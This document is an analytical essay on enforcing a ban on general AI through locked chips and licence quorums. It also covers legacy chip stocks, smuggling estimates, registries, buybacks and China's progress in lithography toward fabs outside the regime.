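If a licence needs k of n signatures, n − k + 1 refusals block it. An attacker would have to steal k keys to forge a licence or destroy n − k + 1 to stop the chips.

A quorum lasts longest if its members change policy independently. Suppose each of the five states has a 20% chance of turning against the ban at some point in 20 years. The chance that at least three turn against it is about 6%. If every licence needed all five signatures, the chance that at least one state would refuse is 67%. But allies tend to change policy together, so if three of the five belong to one alliance, the chance of losing three is much higher than 6%.

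Aarne and Petrie would require more signatures to change the rules than to keep the chips running. All the approving states would have to sign a new set of rules, but a smaller number, such as a majority, could extend the current set when it was about to expire. An individual operating licence might need the signature of only one major state. If a chip only checked licences, any one signer could then authorise a forbidden run. Single-signature licensing is safe only if the chip also enforces a compute limit that no single signer can change, as the guarantee processor is meant to do.

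Unanimity makes the rules hard to abuse but also hard to tighten, because the state least worried about AI decides how strict they are. This is a serious weakness if better algorithms require a lower compute limit. Aarne and Petrie also describe how a state could evade a stricter rule by agreeing to it in public and secretly signing an extension of the old rules for a few hidden data centres. Requiring more signatures for an extension makes this harder, but gives a few states more power to threaten the whole system by withholding theirs.

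### If the signatures stop

Treaties end and institutions lose their funding, so the designers also have to decide what a chip does when no new signature arrives. A default-off chip stops, while a default-on chip keeps running without restrictions.

Default-off chips stop working without the authority's signatures, so the ban would hold even if the authority collapsed. Every state also has a reason to keep the authority working, since its hospitals, banks and army would depend on those chips. But this dependence gives the signers leverage over one another. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that secretly finds a way to unlock its own chips and then refuses to sign for anyone else, disabling its rivals' chips. A government that feared this would want a reserve of unlocked chips, or engineers who already knew how to break the locks, and either would help it violate the ban.

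Default-on chips remove the threat of a shutdown. But a state could escape the ban by paralysing the authority and waiting, and a saboteur who destroyed the keys would leave the chips unrestricted instead of disabled. The ban would last only as long as the institution that issued the signatures.

Aarne and Petrie propose a fallback between the two. A chip whose rules had expired would revert to a restrictive baseline that still allowed any computation on small clusters with slow connections. Models the authorities had already approved could remain usable permanently. This would suit a ban on general AI well, because existing services would continue and nobody could train a large new model. However, Aarne and Petrie consider the fallback very hard to build into early versions, and they expect major states to refuse a rule that could keep them out of frontier research indefinitely. A ban would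 require states to accept such a rule.

The locks also affect whether a state wants to leave. Aarne and Petrie model two rival blocs in which keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, winning an AI race is worth W, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. Breaking out first pays only if

W × (1 − p) × q > 1

where p is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe and q is the chance that the first side to break out wins if it doesn't. If W is 1.5 and p is 10%, q has to be above 74%. If W is 2, a 56% chance is enough, so the result depends heavily on how much governments want to win.

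Locks can raise q, because a state that had secretly unlocked its chips would be racing against rivals whose chips were still locked. Under an agreement that only monitors chips, the rivals could respond as soon as they noticed, so Aarne and Petrie think it would probably be more stable. But all the chips would already be unrestricted, so a collapse could start a very fast race. With locks, a three-of-five quorum would help the rivals, because three of the other four states could sign to release their chips. If all five had to sign, the violator could keep the rivals' chips locked by refusing.

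### The Clipper chip, the H20 and fears of a remote off-switch

Governments and buyers have objected to controls inside chips before. In 1993, the US government announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but let the authorities decrypt them with a stored copy of each chip's key. Two federal agencies each held half of every key, so neither could decrypt calls alone. This did not reassure critics, because both agencies belonged to the same government. In 1994, the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the encryption and defeat the government's access, because only a 16-bit checksum protected the access data. The government soon gave up the plan.

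*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the American think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), treats the Clipper chip as a warning. It recounts that European and Asian firms marketed alternatives by appealing to privacy and sovereignty, while American companies lost business. An operating licence is less intrusive, since the authority learns nothing about what the chip computes, but it raises the same worry about who holds the keys.

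China raised that worry in July 2025. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited claims by American experts that the chips could be tracked or remotely disabled. Nvidia strongly denied that the chips contained any backdoor. Two months earlier, members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act.

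Beijing also had a commercial motive for the accusation, because it uses American controls to justify investment in its own chip makers, such as Biren and Moore Threads. The accusation is therefore weak evidence about the H20, but stronger evidence of how a government will describe a mechanism whose keys a rival holds. This matters for the regime that Scher and colleagues propose, which would need China as a joint leader.

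Allies have similar concerns. CSIS reports that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland reconsidered or abandoned purchases of the American F-35 fighter, partly because they feared US control through its software. Buyers who fear similar control through AI chips may turn to suppliers outside the regime.

An off-switch could also serve purposes other than the ban. Aarne and Petrie warn that a group with enough votes could write a rule that slows down a type of chip used mainly by one state, or threaten to do so to make a leading country share its technology. Inside a country, a government that licensed each device separately could cut off a company or university it disliked. An abusive signer can't switch the chips off instantly and can only refuse the next licence, so the victim has until the current one expires to respond. That is only a few days if licences are that short.

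### Open designs, joint control and private checks

Supporters of these mechanisms propose open designs in response to the charge of hidden backdoors. Aarne and Petrie suggest starting from OpenTitan and Caliptra, two open-source designs for a chip's root of trust. Publishing a design might not be enough, because some people suspect that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two published encryption standards, and a weakness in a physical enclosure would be even harder to find. Aarne and Petrie therefore want engineers from rival states to justify every design choice to one another, and perhaps to design the enclosure together from the start.

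If rivals can't work together that closely, each bloc could build its own guarantee processor. Every device would contain both processors and lock whenever their outputs differed. It could also have two nested enclosures, one from each bloc. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10%. But either bloc could then stop the device by making its own processor disagree, so the arrangement protects much better against a hidden way to unlock chips than against a hidden way to disable them.

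*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an early memo on the sealed enclosure, proposed joint control of the rules, which is the main response to fears of abuse. Aarne and Petrie would also set legal limits on what the system may be used for and install it only on specialised AI chips, not on personal devices. These safeguards address concerns about American control better than concerns about control by a group of great powers. Aarne and Petrie suggest giving smaller states one collective seat among the approvers to win their support.

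Private checking is meant to make the system less intrusive. The memo argues that chips that enforce the rules locally would remove the need for central registries, location tracking and human inspections. Aarne and Petrie, writing later, expect some tracking and inspection to remain necessary because nobody could fully trust the tamper protection without supervision. The memo's supporters expected that, with enough support, they could demonstrate convincing prototypes by the end of 2025, but in April 2026 Ansari still classed the design among those without a working prototype.

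## What happens with chips that lack the mechanism?

Licences, usage limits and tamper protection restrict only the chips that contain them. Manufacturers have already sold millions of AI chips without them, and will sell many more before a government requires them. These legacy chips will work as well after a ban begins as before, without anyone's permission. The regime also has to deal with newer non-compliant chips, whose makers left the mechanism out or whose owners disabled it.

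### The size of the stock

Nobody keeps an official count of the world's AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates the total from company accounts, chip prices and press reports. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (January 2026) put the capacity sold so far at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) gives about 20 million for the end of 2025, of which roughly 16 million were already running.

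Epoch AI calculates that the computing capacity sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that pace held through 2026, the total is now around 50 million H100-equivalents. Google's own chips added 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the quarter before, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

Most of this capacity would be easy to find. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025. The other 29%, nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, is spread among many owners. Epoch AI's *AI chips* traces 72% of the compute sold since 2022 to the United States and about 10% to China.

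Estimates like these are too rough to reveal a missing stockpile. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares its model of Nvidia's sales with a public statement by the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The model's estimate was about 2.5 million Blackwell chips by October 2025, while Huang had said 3 million. That is a difference of nearly half a million chips for one generation from one company. Nvidia's own sales records would be more exact, but they show the first buyer, who may have resold the chips.

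The count also leaves out gaming cards, which some AI developers use. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a top gaming card from 2022, performs about 330 trillion 16-bit operations per second, a third of an H100's speed. A violator would need 3,000 of them to match 1,000 H100s by this measure, and more in practice because gaming cards have less memory and much slower links to one another.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, would exempt most gaming cards by borrowing the definition of an AI chip from American export controls. That definition depends on a chip's performance and whether its maker markets it for data centres. They warn that the exemption would become a serious problem if people learned to train large models on pooled gaming cards, as cryptocurrency miners already do with their machines. They expect that whistleblowers or intelligence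 agencies would notice a very large pool. Monitoring the cards directly would mean monitoring people's home computers.

### Why old chips matter more under a ban

When sales grow quickly, old chips soon become a tiny part of the total. If sales grow by a factor g every year, the share of all capacity ever sold that is more than a years old is

share = 1 / gᵃ

If the total grows by a factor of g = 2.5 each year, chips more than four years old make up 1/39 of it, or about 2.6%. Estimates of how long a new mechanism takes to spread rely on this shrinking share. If makers put the mechanism in new chips, the chips without it would be a small fraction of the total within about four years, even if none were collected.

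A ban on general AI would remove much of the reason for that growth. Suppose the mechanism became mandatory on the day the ban began, and sales then stayed at the level of the year before. Legacy chips would remain a substantial share of the total for decades, even before counting wear:

| Years after the ban begins | Legacy share if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year | Legacy share if sales stay flat |
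|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 63% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 29% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 14% |
| 20 | practically zero | 8% |

If sales stopped altogether, every chip in the world would be a legacy chip.

Even the growth column is less reassuring than it looks, because both columns have the same number of legacy chips. Scher and colleagues argue that a regime can't ignore existing chips just because new ones will soon far outnumber them, since the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. A violator, unlike a company in a commercial race, only has to exceed a fixed limit.

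The longer the mechanism is delayed, the more chips will be sold without it. CNAS's shortest estimate for developing proper mechanisms is 18 months, which would be mid-2028 if counted from now. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year until then, manufacturers would have sold about 200 million H100-equivalents without locks, ten times the total at the end of 2025. Growth may well slow before then. Epoch AI points out that spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and could keep rising at this rate only if AI greatly accelerated the whole economy.

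### How long AI chips last

Without dilution, legacy chips disappear only if they wear out or someone removes them. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020), one of the largest studies of wear, covers the 18,688 Nvidia processors in the American supercomputer Titan over about six years. Their combined running time was more than 100,000 years. Processors in better-cooled positions in the cabinet lasted longer. Titan's operators also had to correct a fault in the circuit boards, so the record mixes ordinary wear with a defect. A violator who kept chips cool and ran them only occasionally could expect them to last longer than Titan's did.

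Newer chips have also stayed in use for a long time. Nvidia began shipping the A100, the H100's predecessor, in June 2020. In late 2025, Michael Intrator, chief executive of the cloud company CoreWeave, said its A100s were fully booked, and Amin Vahdat of Google said some of Google's seven- and eight-year-old AI chips were still in constant use. Both men had a commercial reason to stress long lifetimes, since their companies spread the cost of the chips over about six years. Still, the A100s could not be fully booked if most had failed.

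Companies usually retire chips before they wear out, because newer ones do the same work with less electricity. Leading AI chips are used to train frontier models for a median of 3.9 years after release, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, and then move to other work. Epoch AI assumes a typical lifespan of three to six years, but its *AI Chip Sales* calls the exact figure controversial and does not subtract retired chips from the total. A violator who can't buy new chips would still want the old ones.

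If a fraction d of the chips fails every year, the number left after t years is

N(t) = N₀ × (1 − d)ᵗ

If 5% of the chips are lost each year, 36% still work after 20 years, and if 10% are lost each year, 12% still work. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 7 million would still work in 2045 at the lower rate and about 2.4 million at the higher rate.

Nobody has run AI chips for 20 years, so the constant rate is a guess. Electronic parts tend to fail faster as they age, which would leave fewer chips than the formula gives. But a state could keep some of its chips switched off, so that they wear more slowly, and take spare parts from failed chips.

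### What a hidden 1% could do

If a state hid 1% of the 15 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's earlier count, it would have the equivalent of 150,000 hidden H100s. By the run-time formula, with 8-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, they would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. They would take under three hours to reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose, and about ten days to reach a hundred times that limit.

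Wear over 20 years changes this less than one might expect:

| Yearly loss | Chips left after 20 years | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150,000 | 2.3 hours | 10 days |
| 5% | 54,000 | 6.5 hours | 27 days |
| 10% | 18,000 | 19 hours | 80 days |
| 21% (half fail every three years) | 1,500 | 10 days | 2.7 years |

The last row uses the short end of Epoch AI's range of lifespans and treats every retirement as a failure. Even then, the remaining chips could complete a forbidden run in ten days.

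A higher limit makes the problem much easier. The original 150,000 chips would need 97 days to reach the 10²⁷ FLOP cap that Aguirre proposes. If 10% of the chips were lost each year, those left after 20 years would need more than two years, which gives inspectors far longer to find them.

The state would also have to house the chips. Scher and Thiergart consider it feasible for a state to hide them in clusters of 5,000. Such a cluster draws about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. Around 500 data centres worldwide already have capacity for more than 10 megawatts, and most data centres do no AI work, so a suitable building would not stand out. The 150,000 chips would fill 30 such clusters and need about 180 megawatts. A navy could supply some of that from its own reactors instead of the public grid.

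Training across 30 sites is slower than training at one, because the sites have to exchange results over longer, lower-bandwidth connections. Scher and Thiergart think an extra cost of around 30% would be well within a state's budget. Even if the slower connections halved the chips' utilisation, the run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take less than five hours.

Power use won't become a weaker clue for inspectors looking for old chips, because those chips don't become more efficient. An H100 hidden in 2027 will draw as much power per operation in 2045 as it did when new. Scher and Thiergart expect the clue to weaken in general because new chips do more work per watt. Hiding old chips at more sites also means that more people have to keep the secret.

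### How many chips smugglers have moved

Smuggling into China shows that hiding 1% is realistic. Tavenner cites an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips, which is close to two published figures that measure different things. The newsletter ChinaTalk put the total for 2024 and 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates 466,000 physical chips. Because many were newer and faster models, they equal about 660,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

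Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The first started from court cases and press investigations, which allege the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI adjusted that total for allegations that may be false and for undetected smuggling, with a central guess that about a quarter of the smuggling had come to light. This gave a median of about 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells, which gave a median of about 700,000. The combined estimate has a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

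The two methods agree fairly well, but both depend on guesses about unobserved trade. Documents show very little of it. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records for the six months from July 2025 and found universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips. It also found 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025, and says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. Customs figures suggest a much larger flow. Epoch AI reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

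Even the manufacturer can lose track of its chips. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but when Nvidia catalogued Megaspeed's equipment, it found servers equivalent to about 86,000. Epoch AI considers it possible that none of the missing 50,000 went to China, but nobody outside Megaspeed seems to know where they are.

These smugglers were hiding chips from American officials. The Chinese government had little reason to look for them, and selling such chips inside China is legal. Under a regime led by both countries, China would have to declare the chips, and other states would have to check the declaration. Epoch AI's range is too wide to show whether the declaration was complete. If China declared 290,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, that could be the whole stock or less than a fifth of it.

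### Registering and gathering the chips

Scher and Thiergart rate a registry of chip owners and locations as highly feasible within a year. Operators would declare their chips and update the entry whenever they sold or moved one. Inspectors would check the registered serial numbers against a random sample of chips and use cameras to watch for chips leaving the building. The START treaty on nuclear weapons allowed this kind of continuous monitoring at the gates of certain factories.

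The registry would have to include almost every chip. If it covered 99.9% of 15 million H100-equivalents, the 15,000 left out could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a day. To leave fewer than 1,000 unregistered, it would have to cover more than 99.99%. At today's probable total of 50 million, the same limit would allow it to miss only one in 50,000.

Scher and colleagues reject a purely voluntary registry because some owners would refuse, and the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips. Their draft adds mandatory reporting, supply-chain records, challenge inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Scher and Thiergart want governments to treat AI chips as seriously as nuclear material, but they concede that a lost chip is hard to find because it looks like any other computer from a distance. In 2024 they recommended that governments start early by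 tracking H100 resales throughout 2025. Nvidia did not announce its own tracking requirement for overseas cloud companies until 30 November 2026.

Chips would be easier to count if people and companies kept them in a small number of monitored data centres, while still owning them. Scher and Thiergart suggest tax incentives or help with infrastructure for universities and small companies that move their chips there. A government could also build a shared computing service cheap enough that these owners would no longer need their own chips. Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI chips on military sites, where inspection would be much harder.

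The draft agreement would require consolidation of any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents. Smaller clusters would be exempt, and 10,000 owners with 16 each would hold 160,000 H100-equivalents outside monitoring, slightly more than the hidden stock in the example. A state or criminal network would have to collect these chips, and buying thousands of small clusters would be conspicuous.

Consolidation protects much better against secret violations than against open ones. A state that expelled the inspectors would already have its chips assembled and connected. One million H100s in monitored sites could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 21 minutes, so other states would have no time to respond. Even fully counted chips therefore need a lock of some kind.

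### Adding controls to chips already in use

A firmware update is the fastest way to add a lock, and with the cooperation of five companies it could reach most of the world's computing capacity. But an owner can decline the update, as Scher and colleagues point out, and a state with a secret stock of chips certainly would. Inspectors could watch the installation on declared chips and return to check that nobody had restored the old version. Even then, the lock would be only as strong as the chips' existing security features, which engineers designed for other purposes.

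Scher and Thiergart describe a control that requires no change to the chip. Technicians would divide a data centre into pods of, for example, 128 chips. The slow connection out of each pod could carry the text of questions and answers, but not the large adjustments that chips exchange during training. Inspectors and cameras would check the cables and switches, so nobody would have to reveal any code. They think this may be one of the most effective options if governments need verification soon. The slow connections would hamper services that handle images or video, and training methods that need less communication would weaken the control.

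Inspectors could also examine the code for a permitted job, record how much power the chips draw while running it, and compare later readings with that record. Without this baseline, a violator could disguise training as answering questions by running it more slowly. If training usually keeps chips 40% busy and answering questions keeps them 20% busy, the disguise would only double the training time. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the method could be ready in less than two years, though inspectors would need temporary access to very sensitive code.

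Technicians would add a lock to an existing chip or server by sealing it in a box with its own guarantee processor, as in the FlexHEG design. Scher and Thiergart estimate that developing the boxes would take one to two years, and producing and fitting them about another year. New AI chips with the same protection would take two to five years, because they are much harder to design and manufacture. That includes time to replace existing chips, and replacement would be slower under a ban.

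Enclosing existing chips would be an enormous job but not an impossible one. If each enclosure held a server with eight chips, the 20 million chips sold by the end of 2025 would need 2.5 million enclosures, or about 6,800 a day for a year. Every major state would also have to trust that nobody had planted a backdoor in the enclosures. The estimate dates from 2024, and Ansari knew of no working prototype in April 2026. Retrofitting also has the same weakness as firmware, because technicians can enclose only the chips they can find.

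### Buying back or destroying chips

A buyback would give owners a reason to come forward. Huang's figures for the H100's generation, 4 million chips for $100 billion, imply an average price of $25,000. At that price, buying back 20 million H100-equivalents would cost $500 billion, about half the industry's annual spending on AI chips and data centres. Newer chips cost less per unit of computing power, so the actual cost would be lower.

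A buyback would have to compete with black-market prices. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and a ban would probably raise that further. Buying 150,000 H100s at $50,000 each would cost $7.5 billion, which is cheap for a group of great powers. That price might attract dealers, bankrupt companies and small laboratories, but a state keeping chips to break the ban wouldn't sell them at any price.

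Only destroying a declared chip permanently prevents its use in a breakout. Scher and colleagues rejected destruction, even though it would lengthen the breakout time, because it would end the safe use of existing models. Scher and Thiergart mention switching the chips off as a milder measure for emergencies. Inspectors can easily confirm that a chip draws no power, and governments can reverse the decision. But the economic cost would be high while the shutdown lasted, and a state could switch its chips back on as soon as it expelled the inspectors.

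Destroying the declared chips would also make hidden ones more valuable. If governments scrapped the other 99% of the world's stock, the state with 150,000 secret H100s would own the largest supply of AI compute, and its rivals would need newly made chips to compete.

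## Could new chip factories arise outside the regime?

Legacy chips wear out, but a fab that leaves out the enforcement mechanism can keep making unlocked chips. A regime can require the mechanism only at fabs that its members control or can cut off from supplies. Those fabs now make most of the world's advanced chips, because nearly every fab depends on the same few suppliers.

### Why governments can require a lock

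A lithography machine shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the circuit pattern, onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. Light with a shorter wavelength prints finer patterns, so the most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, while the older generation uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The best DUV machines, known as immersion DUV, print smaller circuits by using a layer of water between the lens and the wafer.

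A fab can also expose the same layer several times, a slow technique called multipatterning that lets immersion DUV machines make chips of the 7-nanometre (7 nm) generation. Chipmakers label generations in nanometres, and a smaller number means more transistors fit into the same area.

Only ASML has built commercial EUV machines. Each contains more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, with the AI Futures Project, 2026). ASML also has 98.7% of the market for immersion DUV machines. In 2019 the United States pushed the Netherlands to block the sale of an EUV machine to China, and export controls have kept all EUV machines out of China since.

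Governments could use the same pressure to enforce a ban. A fab that left the lock out of its chips would get no new machines, spare parts or maintenance.

### Ansari's closing window

Ansari argues that this leverage is temporary and may run out at about the time the locks are ready. By CNAS's estimates, firms that started today would have locked chips in wide use between mid-2032 and late 2034. Ansari expects governments to lose the leverage around 2032 in a pessimistic case, which even the fastest programme would barely beat, and around 2036 in an optimistic one, which would leave one to four years to spare.

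These dates are rough judgements. They also combine two developments, the growth of new fabs in restricted countries and the spread of training methods that work across distant sites, so they don't show when new fabs alone would end the leverage.

A ban needs the leverage for longer than Ansari's comparison suggests. Even if every new chip had a lock by 2034, a fab could open outside the regime in 2040 and make chips without one. A 20-year ban that began today would last until the end of 2046, and the regime would have to prevent such fabs throughout.

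### What an outside producer needs

If China refused to join the regime or later left, it would be the outside producer with the best chance of success. Its government wants a complete domestic chip industry and has the money and engineers to attempt one.

The table lists what such a producer needs. Most of the Chinese shares come from Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, and the photoresist figure comes from James (2026), *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. The figures for Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, come from Epoch AI. The last column is an inference from how export controls have worked so far.

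| What a producer needs | How far China supplies itself | How well outsiders could watch it |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | 18% of purchases in 2025, mostly for older chips and packaging | Well while ASML sells and services them, badly once China builds its own |
| Tools that etch, coat and measure wafers | Over 40% for etching and coating, 25% for measuring | Badly, because fabs use similar tools for ordinary chips |
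| Photoresist, a light-sensitive coating | Under 1% of the type for immersion machines | Fairly well while foreign firms supply it |
| High-bandwidth memory, stacked chips that feed data to the processor | Enough for about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 | Partly, because the makers are few but smugglers can move the stacks |
| Packaging, which joins processor and memory | Domestic plants, unproven on the largest packages | Badly, because ordinary chips need packaging too |
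| Designs and software | Huawei's own, with software years behind Nvidia's | Hardly at all, because both are files |
| Skilled staff | Thousands of engineers, some of them from ASML and TSMC | Hardly at all |

Skilled staff may be the most important input to a new chip factory, and they are the hardest for outsiders to monitor. In a 2021 CSET survey, seven industry experts rated skilled staff about as important to China's toolmakers as investment, blueprints and access to foreign machines combined. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, hired Liang Mong Song, who had worked at TSMC and Samsung, and in less than a year he raised the share of working chips on its 14 nm line from 3% to 95%. Low and colleagues note that data privacy laws limit how far ASML can track its former employees.

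Parts are also hard to track. Chinese engineers have reportedly built an EUV prototype with parts from older ASML machines and second-hand markets, where networks of intermediary companies hide the buyer. About 100 recent graduates work on taking such parts apart and copying them.

Memory has been the tightest limit so far. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks of high-bandwidth memory before American controls took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI estimates that this is enough for one to two million of Huawei's chips and expects it to run out in 2026. Huawei has responded by designing one version of its newest chip, the Ascend 950, around slower memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity.

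### A forecast from ASML's history

Low and colleagues forecast when chipmakers will use Chinese-built machines for large-scale commercial production. They make separate forecasts for immersion DUV machines that can make 7 nm chips and EUV machines that can make 5 nm chips. A laboratory machine that produces light or a few working chips doesn't count. ASML shipped its first EUV machines in 2006, but chipmakers started commercial production with its EUV tools only in 2019.

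One approach uses ASML's history as a base rate, starting from the assumption that China will take about as long as ASML and its customers did to reach commercial 7 nm production. TSMC began that production in 2018, 30 years after the first DUV research machine appeared in 1988. Adding 30 years to the 2002 founding of SMEE, the Shanghai company that has traditionally led China's effort, gives 2032. A second count starts from ASML's first commercial DUV machine in 1991, 27 years before TSMC's 7 nm production. Adding 27 years to 2011, the year of SMEE's first comparable machine, gives 2038.

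The other method matches China's best machine to the ASML machine it most resembles. In 2025, SMIC was testing a prototype from the start-up Yuliangsheng. Low and colleagues consider the prototype about as good as ASML's machines of 2007. ASML took eight years from that point to build a machine capable of 7 nm, and TSMC began commercial production three years later. At the same pace, China would have a machine capable of 7 nm in 2033 and begin commercial production in 2036.

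| Milestone for Chinese machines | Counting from the start of the industry | Matching individual machines |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV for 7 nm chips, at commercial scale | 2032–2038 | 2033–2036 |
| EUV for 5 nm chips, at commercial scale | 2038–2044 | 2037–2039 |

One company's experience is weak evidence, and changing the starting date alone shifts some of the estimates by six years. Low and colleagues also acknowledge that SMEE began nearly from scratch, while ASML grew out of earlier work at the Dutch electronics company Philips.

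Several advantages could help China develop EUV lithography faster than ASML did. Its engineers know which approach worked, so they can skip dead ends such as ASML's attempt to make EUV light from xenon before switching to tin. China's state chip fund has about $48 billion to invest in its current phase. AI could also help with software and simulations, though Low and colleagues call the size of that effect a large source of uncertainty. Existing models would still help in this way under a ban.

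The main reason to expect slower progress is that toolmakers learn by watching their machines process real wafers, and Chinese fabs have avoided Chinese lithography machines whenever they could buy from ASML. The Chinese toolmaker SMEE built a prototype of a 90 nm machine in 2011 and has sold almost none of the machines commercially since.

Analysts at the bank UBS agree with Low and colleagues about EUV but expect DUV sooner. According to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026), they think China could produce immersion DUV machines in volume between 2028 and 2031 and is unlikely to develop EUV machines within a decade. The DUV forecasts differ partly because UBS is forecasting when China will produce the machines, whereas Low and colleagues are forecasting when fabs will use them to make 7 nm chips at scale. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis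 expects even faster progress, with fully Chinese DUV machines and early, pre-commercial EUV machines by 2030.

### The Shanghai machines

On 27 July 2026, five weeks after the forecast, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company had started making immersion DUV machines. A source told Reuters that the company was Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). The company planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The first were to go to SMIC, the chipmaker Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT.

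*'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) reports that ASML expects to ship 130 immersion machines in 2026 and plans to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027. Aishengna's output would therefore be about 4% of ASML's in 2026 and 12% in 2027 if it meets its target. That is doubtful, because its machines still need important parts from Japan and supplier delays have held back its 2026 output.

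Fabs also can't make chips at scale with Aishengna's machines as soon as they ship. They will first test the machines on their production lines, which can take months. According to analysts at JP Morgan, volume production depends on how many chips work, how precisely the layers line up, and how fast and reliably the machine runs over thousands of wafers. Aishengna has published none of these figures. ASML's best immersion machine processes 330 wafers an hour.

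The announcement suggests that the forecast's DUV dates are slightly late, but it doesn't refute the forecast, which is about 7 nm production at scale. Yuliangsheng, whose engineers now work for Aishengna, had been aiming to start mass production in 2027 at the earliest. The Financial Times also compared its prototype to an ASML model that came out two years after the machines Low and colleagues used for their match. Starting from that model, their method gives 2031 to 2034. James still uses 2038, the latest date in the original range.

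Progress on EUV is slower. The Chinese prototype, completed in early 2025, produces EUV light but had not made a working chip by August 2026. The government wants chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic.

The EUV light is still too weak. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts, compared with roughly 600 watts in ASML's production machines. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* warns that posturing and misperception can distort how outsiders read Chinese announcements about lithography. Tom's Hardware gives an example from March 2025, when Chinese media reported that Huawei would begin mass production with EUV in 2026. No primary source ever confirmed the report.

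### What China's fabs already make

China doesn't need to build its own lithography machines to make AI chips, because it imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. SMIC makes 7 nm chips on ASML machines. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce chips worth 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 4% of the 23 million it expects from Nvidia. Huawei would be far behind in a commercial race, but about every ten hours it would make 1,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a training run that Scher and colleagues would forbid.

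Huawei's output should change little until 2028 and could then rise quickly. If Huawei relied only on Chinese-made memory, Epoch AI expects it would produce around a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output. In an optimistic case for Chinese memory makers, it could produce 12 to 18 million in 2030, close to the 20 million that all manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025.

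Epoch AI traces about 10% of the compute sold since 2022 to China, including Chinese-made chips. Part of that capacity is at Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate how much heat the centre's rooftop cooling units could remove, and from that how much power the chips inside could use. They then used Huawei's sales history to work out which chips were probably there.

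Horinger's estimated capacity is about 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7% of that of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. By the run-time formula, at 40% utilisation, Horinger could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about four hours and Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP in about six months. DeepSeek is planning a site of similar capacity in the same region, with at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026).

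Those run times may be underestimates, because Huawei's software wastes more of its chips' speed than Nvidia's does. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, it couldn't complete the run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia's chips. A state determined to break the ban would have a strong reason to solve such problems.

### How visible a secret fab would be

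Ansari cites work that rates monitoring new fab construction as technically ready, and notes that satellite images and electricity data could confirm that a fab had shut down. Neither method would show what a working fab was making. An immersion DUV fab that makes chips for cars could look much the same from above as one that makes AI chips, so inspectors would have to go inside.

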